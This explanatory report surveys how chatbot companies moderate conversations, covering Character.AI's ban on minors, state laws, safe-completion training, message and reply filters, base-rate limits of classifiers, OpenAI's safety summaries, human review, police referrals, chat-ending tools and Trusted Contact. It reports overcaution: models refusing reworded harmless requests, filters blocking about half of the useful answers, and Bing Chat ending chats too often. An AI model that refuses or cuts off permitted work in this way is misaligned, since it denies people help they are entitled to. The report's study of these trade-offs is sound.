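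After lawsuits over the deaths of young users, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, and it completed the change that November. They could still make videos and stories. Banning these chats for minors is simpler than separating acceptable conversations from harmful ones, but it also blocks harmless fictional chats, and it works only if the company can recognise minors.

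The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' conversations, TechSpot reported that November. A buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to Character.AI's statement on the auction, the service will keep running and users' data will go to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

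That exception presumably covers only the minors whom Character.AI identified. If a 15-year-old registered as an adult undetected, the new owner could receive years of their intimate role-play. Adults' chats also go to the new owner, although those users chose to confide in Character.AI.

### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, places few limits on what a companion chatbot may discuss with adults. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services.

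If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. These duties depend on what the operator knows, so they may not apply if it fails to notice that a user is a teenager. OpenAI's rules for teenagers are stricter, since the law doesn't ban written romantic role-play.

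New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users of any age regularly that they are not talking to a human. It is easy to check whether the reminders are given, but there is little reason to expect them to loosen the attachment of someone who has chosen a chatbot as a partner, because that person already knows it isn't human.

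### Whether bans move people elsewhere

A ban can work well against content that users don't want. Complaints that Replika sexually harassed users fell sharply after the company restricted erotic role-play, and users who had asked the chatbot to stop had no need to seek such content elsewhere.

People who want the content can often find it. 404 Media describes users who act out erotic scenes with Claude, Gemini and other chatbots whether or not the terms allow it, and who build companions on services that forbid them. Others switch services, as one person in the addiction study did when they left Character.AI for a service without a filter. If a large company has a strict rule, some of its most determined users may therefore move to services with weaker protections against self-harm or abuse.

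Many of the Character.AI users in the year-long survey gave up chatbots, so other people will sometimes stop if continuing takes more effort. Neither that survey nor individual stories show how much use a ban prevents and how much it moves elsewhere.

Character.AI's exclusion of teenagers offers a chance to test whether sexual role-play falls overall or moves to other apps. The keystroke records that Maheux and colleagues analysed end in September 2025, two months before the change, but with another year of data the researchers could follow the same users. They would also need to compare how the apps responded to sexual role-play, since a teenager who moved to a worse chatbot could be less safe than before.

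## Moderation of conversations and accounts

Large chatbots have several layers of moderation to enforce rules such as a ban on harassment. The developer trains the model to decline or limit some answers. Classifiers check messages and replies, and other software looks for patterns across a conversation or an account. People review some of what the software flags, and the company can then warn or ban the user.

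| Layer | What it can draw on | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Everything in the context window | Earlier chats outside the window, and motives the user hides |
| Classifier on the message | The user's words | How safely the model would have answered |
| Classifier on the reply | The model's words | What the user will do with them |
| Check on a conversation or account | Many messages together | Whether they describe real life or fiction |
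| Human review | A flagged chat and its surroundings | Chats that nothing flagged |
| Action on an account | The user's record with that company | What the user does on another service |

### Partial answers instead of flat refusals

Developers used to train models either to answer a risky request or to refuse it, so a model's response depended on how suspicious the request sounded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's model o3 fully answered one question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused another that asked for the same information in different words.

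OpenAI trained GPT-5 to concentrate on the safety of its answer instead of guessing the user's motive. The model can answer in full, give general information without the details that would make harm easier, or refuse and suggest something safer. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to hurt someone. During reinforcement learning, each answer to a risky request earns the reward

r = h · s,

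where h is its helpfulness and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed and dangerous answer scores h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their safety training. Outside reviewers compared how the two versions answered 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. The new version also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. Reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the version trained to refuse more helpful in 30%.

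The gain in helpfulness is therefore much larger than the gain in safety. Automatic grading found slightly more failures on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although Yuan and colleagues think these were mostly minor. They also graded each answer separately, so the study can't show whether several partial answers might be dangerous when combined.

Users mind partial answers much less than refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 question-and-answer pairs. General information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and people's actual motives made almost no difference to their reactions. But the nine models in the study rarely answered this way, and six reward models undervalued such answers, so training on their scores could discourage partial answers. *ALTSTEER*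 (2026) describes a related method that keeps the refusal but steers the model towards explaining it and offering an alternative.

Training also affects how a chatbot responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update reduced unsatisfactory answers in such conversations by 65 to 80%, judged by the company's own standard.

### Filters before and after the reply

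Classifiers can catch some of what training misses. Anthropic uses versions of Claude as classifiers, each of which checks for a particular kind of violation during the conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam, for instance, the software can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, and in a few cases it can stop the reply. Anthropic also compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. This method can identify images that investigators have already catalogued, but not abusive conversations.

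A company can filter the user's message, the model's reply or both. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 1,250 prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. Annotators wrote the prompts and deliberately made many of them harmful, so the study's rates of harmful content are far higher than in ordinary use.

| What the filter checked | Safe, relevant answers shown | Harmful answers shown |
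|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.0% | 3.7% |
| The user's message | 47.8% | 1.3% |
| The model's reply | 85.7% | 2.4% |
| Both | 45.8% | 1.0% |
| The reply, with rewriting if flagged | 95.0% | 2.4% |

Filtering both the user's messages and the model's replies removed about three-quarters of the harmful answers, but also about half of the useful ones. A filter on the user's messages blocks many requests that the model would have handled safely. For example, someone who mentions self-harm might get a standard notice about the rules instead of a sympathetic reply with a crisis line.

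In the last option, a second model rewrites a flagged reply and the filter checks it again. Human readers judged all 117 rewritten replies safe and relevant, but a closer review found that some rewrites in conversations close to self-harm had dropped the crisis resources. The safety and relevance scores did not reflect this omission. Rewriting also can't help when the filter fails to flag a reply, as happened with 30 of the 46 harmful replies.

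The three filters ranked in the same order on 5,654 public prompts, but the differences between them were smaller. Filtering replies forces the company either to delay the text until the check is finished or to withdraw it after the user has begun to read. An agent may have sent an email or made a payment before the check happens.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 95% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

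In general, if p is the share of conversations that are harmful, t the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If harm is ten times rarer, only about 1% of flags are right. If harm stays at its original rate but the false alarm rate falls to 0.1%, 49% of flags are right. A company can usually reduce false alarms by raising the score needed for a flag, but it will then miss more harmful conversations.

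A second classifier of the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged conversations, would raise the share from 9% to 90% if the two made unrelated errors. Their errors would probably be related, because if one wrongly flags a violent novel, the other is likely to do the same. Pasted text causes this kind of error in practice. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used word lists to search chat logs for abuse, and found threats in only 0.023% of users' messages and insults in 0.086%. When the researchers turned off a rule that discounted matches in long messages, which often contain pasted books, fiction or code, the number of flags of each kind rose by about a third.

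A company's response to a flag should therefore depend on how sure it is that the flag is correct. If 9% of flags are correct, it may still be sensible to show everyone flagged a helpline number, because showing it to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. Banning them all would punish about ten innocent people for every guilty one. Checking all 10,940 flags by hand would take about 365 hours of staff time, at two minutes each.

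### Patterns spread over many messages

A single request for an insulting message might be for a comic speech, but forty in a month, all aimed at the same former partner, suggest harassment. A classifier that judges each message separately could pass all forty, because none is alarming alone. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped messages from the children's gaming platform into 50-line conversations because the same line can be innocent or part of grooming, depending on the lines around it.

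Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Suppose again that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and that a certain kind of remark is twice as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. One such remark raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, far too low to act on. Ten such remarks double the odds ten times, from 1:999 to roughly even, which raises the probability to 51%.

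This calculation treats each remark as independent evidence, but remarks in the same conversation often aren't independent. A novelist who writes ten violent scenes has one reason for all of them, so the tenth scene adds almost no evidence to the first nine. Software that counts each scene as new evidence will eventually rate the novelist as very likely to be dangerous.

Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for problems with an account, such as an automated influence operation whose separate posts look ordinary. There is little public evidence on how well such methods work. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores for three systems that use the whole conversation, but they were tested on artificial conversations, which are probably much tidier than real ones.

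A company that relies on patterns can also overlook a single alarming message, which may explain the missing parental alerts in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

A pattern can also extend over several chats. On Monday, someone might describe a plan to hurt a relative, then on Thursday ask an ordinary-looking question about the relative's routine. If Monday's chat isn't in the context window, the model can't connect the two.

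OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes the company's safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. For now they cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much of the past it should cover and how long to take it into account.

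OpenAI separates these safety summaries from the memory used for personalization, which might lead ChatGPT to suggest vegetarian restaurants, for example. The summaries are meant to make ChatGPT calm a conversation down, withhold details or direct the user to sources of help.

The company tested ChatGPT on difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations, and counted how often it gave the intended safe response.

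| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Improved by 50% | Improved by 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Improved by 39% | Improved by 52% |

The second row is more relevant to safety summaries. Within one conversation, earlier messages are usually still in the context window, so the first row mainly reflects training the model to use them.

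OpenAI gave no starting rates and did not specify whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If ChatGPT responded safely in 40% of cases before the update, a relative gain of 50% would raise that share to 60%, while a gain of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90%.

OpenAI also scored the summaries themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is harder to interpret because it could mean that most summaries had a trivial flaw, or that five in six were perfect and one in six was badly wrong. A false note that someone threatened a relative is much worse than a wrong date. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement who or what did the scoring.

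In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for most people, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT treats someone who was given a summary by mistake. OpenAI published no false alarm rate, no retention period and no evidence about what happened to real users. It also didn't mention whether people can see, correct or delete the summaries.

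### Remembering what a user wants forgotten

ChatGPT can use limited safety context even when memory is off. If turning off memory also turned off safety summaries, some of the people who most need the protection could lose it. Someone who writes about suicide one night may delete the chat the next morning out of embarrassment. They may still be at risk, but a chatbot that remembered nothing would answer their next question as it would anyone else's. A person planning to attack someone has an even stronger reason to clear their history.

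But a mistaken safety note can have the opposite effect from intent legitimation and make a harmless request look dangerous. Suppose ChatGPT records that the crime novelist from the earlier example asked how to follow a woman's car, but leaves out the novel. It might then be guarded about ordinary questions for some time, without the novelist knowing why. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a blog post based on OpenAI's announcement of 30 October, when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will become more cautious with information that could be misused.

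People may also confide less if they can't take back what they said, as the survey on emotional support suggested. No layer of moderation can help people who feel suicidal if they stop mentioning it.

A short retention period and a narrow scope make the trade-off more reasonable. OpenAI could also let users read and dispute notes about self-harm, since those notes are meant to help them. The case for showing users notes about harm to others is weaker, because notifying users immediately could warn someone planning an attack. An outside auditor could check a sample of those notes instead.

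### Human reviewers and account bans

Software sends the more worrying cases to people. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes reviewers who read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a more detailed investigation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to detect new ones. Users can appeal. Anthropic also issues warnings and closes accounts in severe cases.

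Reviewers can recognise a novel or a joke that software misses, but they only see what the company has chosen to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators once looked for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes another limit, volume, with a tiny group unable to keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

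Review also means that strangers read intimate conversations, and not only for safety reasons. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information.

Software can do some of this work without showing the text to anyone at the company. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a system for business customers that looks for risky patterns across interactions and reports only the type of activity it finds to OpenAI. But to contest a mistake, the customer has to share relevant information with OpenAI, giving up some of the privacy the system protects.

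OpenAI informs the police when reviewers see an imminent and credible threat to other people, and did so more than 200 times between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not report the number of arrests or mistakes. OpenAI has promised regular safety reports but has not committed to including the number of banned accounts.

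To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer. The accusation was that for two months he had talked with ChatGPT about how he would attack the police and kill his son, who was eight. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the child's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell whether the chatbot had discouraged him, played along or introduced some of the ideas.

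A ban stops someone from using one account, and it can protect others if the person was using the chatbot to write threats or plan an attack. It helps a compulsive or delusional user much less, because they may lose a familiar source of support and look for a more permissive chatbot. Neither company has published evidence on what people do after a ban.

### When the chatbot ends the conversation

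A milder option is to end a single chat. Microsoft's Bing Chat did this years ago. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) notes that users complained it ended chats too often, probably because Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output.

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two Claude models a tool for ending chats in rare cases of persistent abuse. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) explains that Claude should use it only after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks Claude to end the chat. Anthropic added the tool mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. In tests, Claude had shown what Anthropic calls a pattern of apparent distress when users sought harmful content. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status.

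After Claude ends a chat, the user can immediately start a new one or continue from an edited earlier message, so nobody permanently loses a long conversation if Claude ends it by mistake. A new chat also drops the earlier exchanges that may have been pushing the replies in a harmful direction, whereas an edited one keeps everything before the edit. Ending a chat does little to stop a determined user. Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends chats, how often it does so by mistake, or whether people behave differently afterwards.

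OpenAI announced a stricter version in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat itself if the user seems preoccupied with violence or with seriously hurting someone. Constantin reports that OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if the company deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether to cut off a user who might be at imminent risk of hurting themselves or someone else. Anthropic tells Claude not to end the chat in such cases, presumably because leaving would remove a chance to help. OpenAI's approach could interrupt a harmful obsession before more replies feed it, but it could also cut off an angry person whom a few more calm messages might have persuaded to see a friend or a doctor. Without results from either approach, it is unclear which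 prevents more harm.

### Trusted Contact

For people at risk of suicide, neither a ban nor a police visit seems a good response. TechIssuesToday reported that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police because such conversations are uniquely private and police wellness checks can do harm. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a woman who asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note, and notes that a human therapist would have been obliged to report the danger.

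Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to release in May 2026, offers a third possibility. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it works as follows:

1. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to begin.
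3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, ideally within an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It gives the general reason and advice on how to talk to the user, but no part of the chat.

Human review matters here because software that looks for rare events produces false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that even after review, a notification may not reflect exactly what someone is going through. A one-hour review is quick but can still be too slow in an emergency, so ChatGPT also directs people to crisis lines and emergency services.

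The warning in the second step lets the user reach the contact before OpenAI does. It could also make a frightened user stop talking or remove the contact, which users can do at any time. Leaving out the transcript protects privacy, but the message still reveals that self-harm came up. That could be dangerous if the contact is a controlling partner who insisted on being chosen.

OpenAI bases the feature on evidence that social connection helps protect people from suicide, but it has released no figures on how many people have signed up, how many notifications were mistaken or whether anyone got help sooner. The feature also doesn't help people who have nobody to name, and loneliness is one of the reasons people confide in a chatbot.
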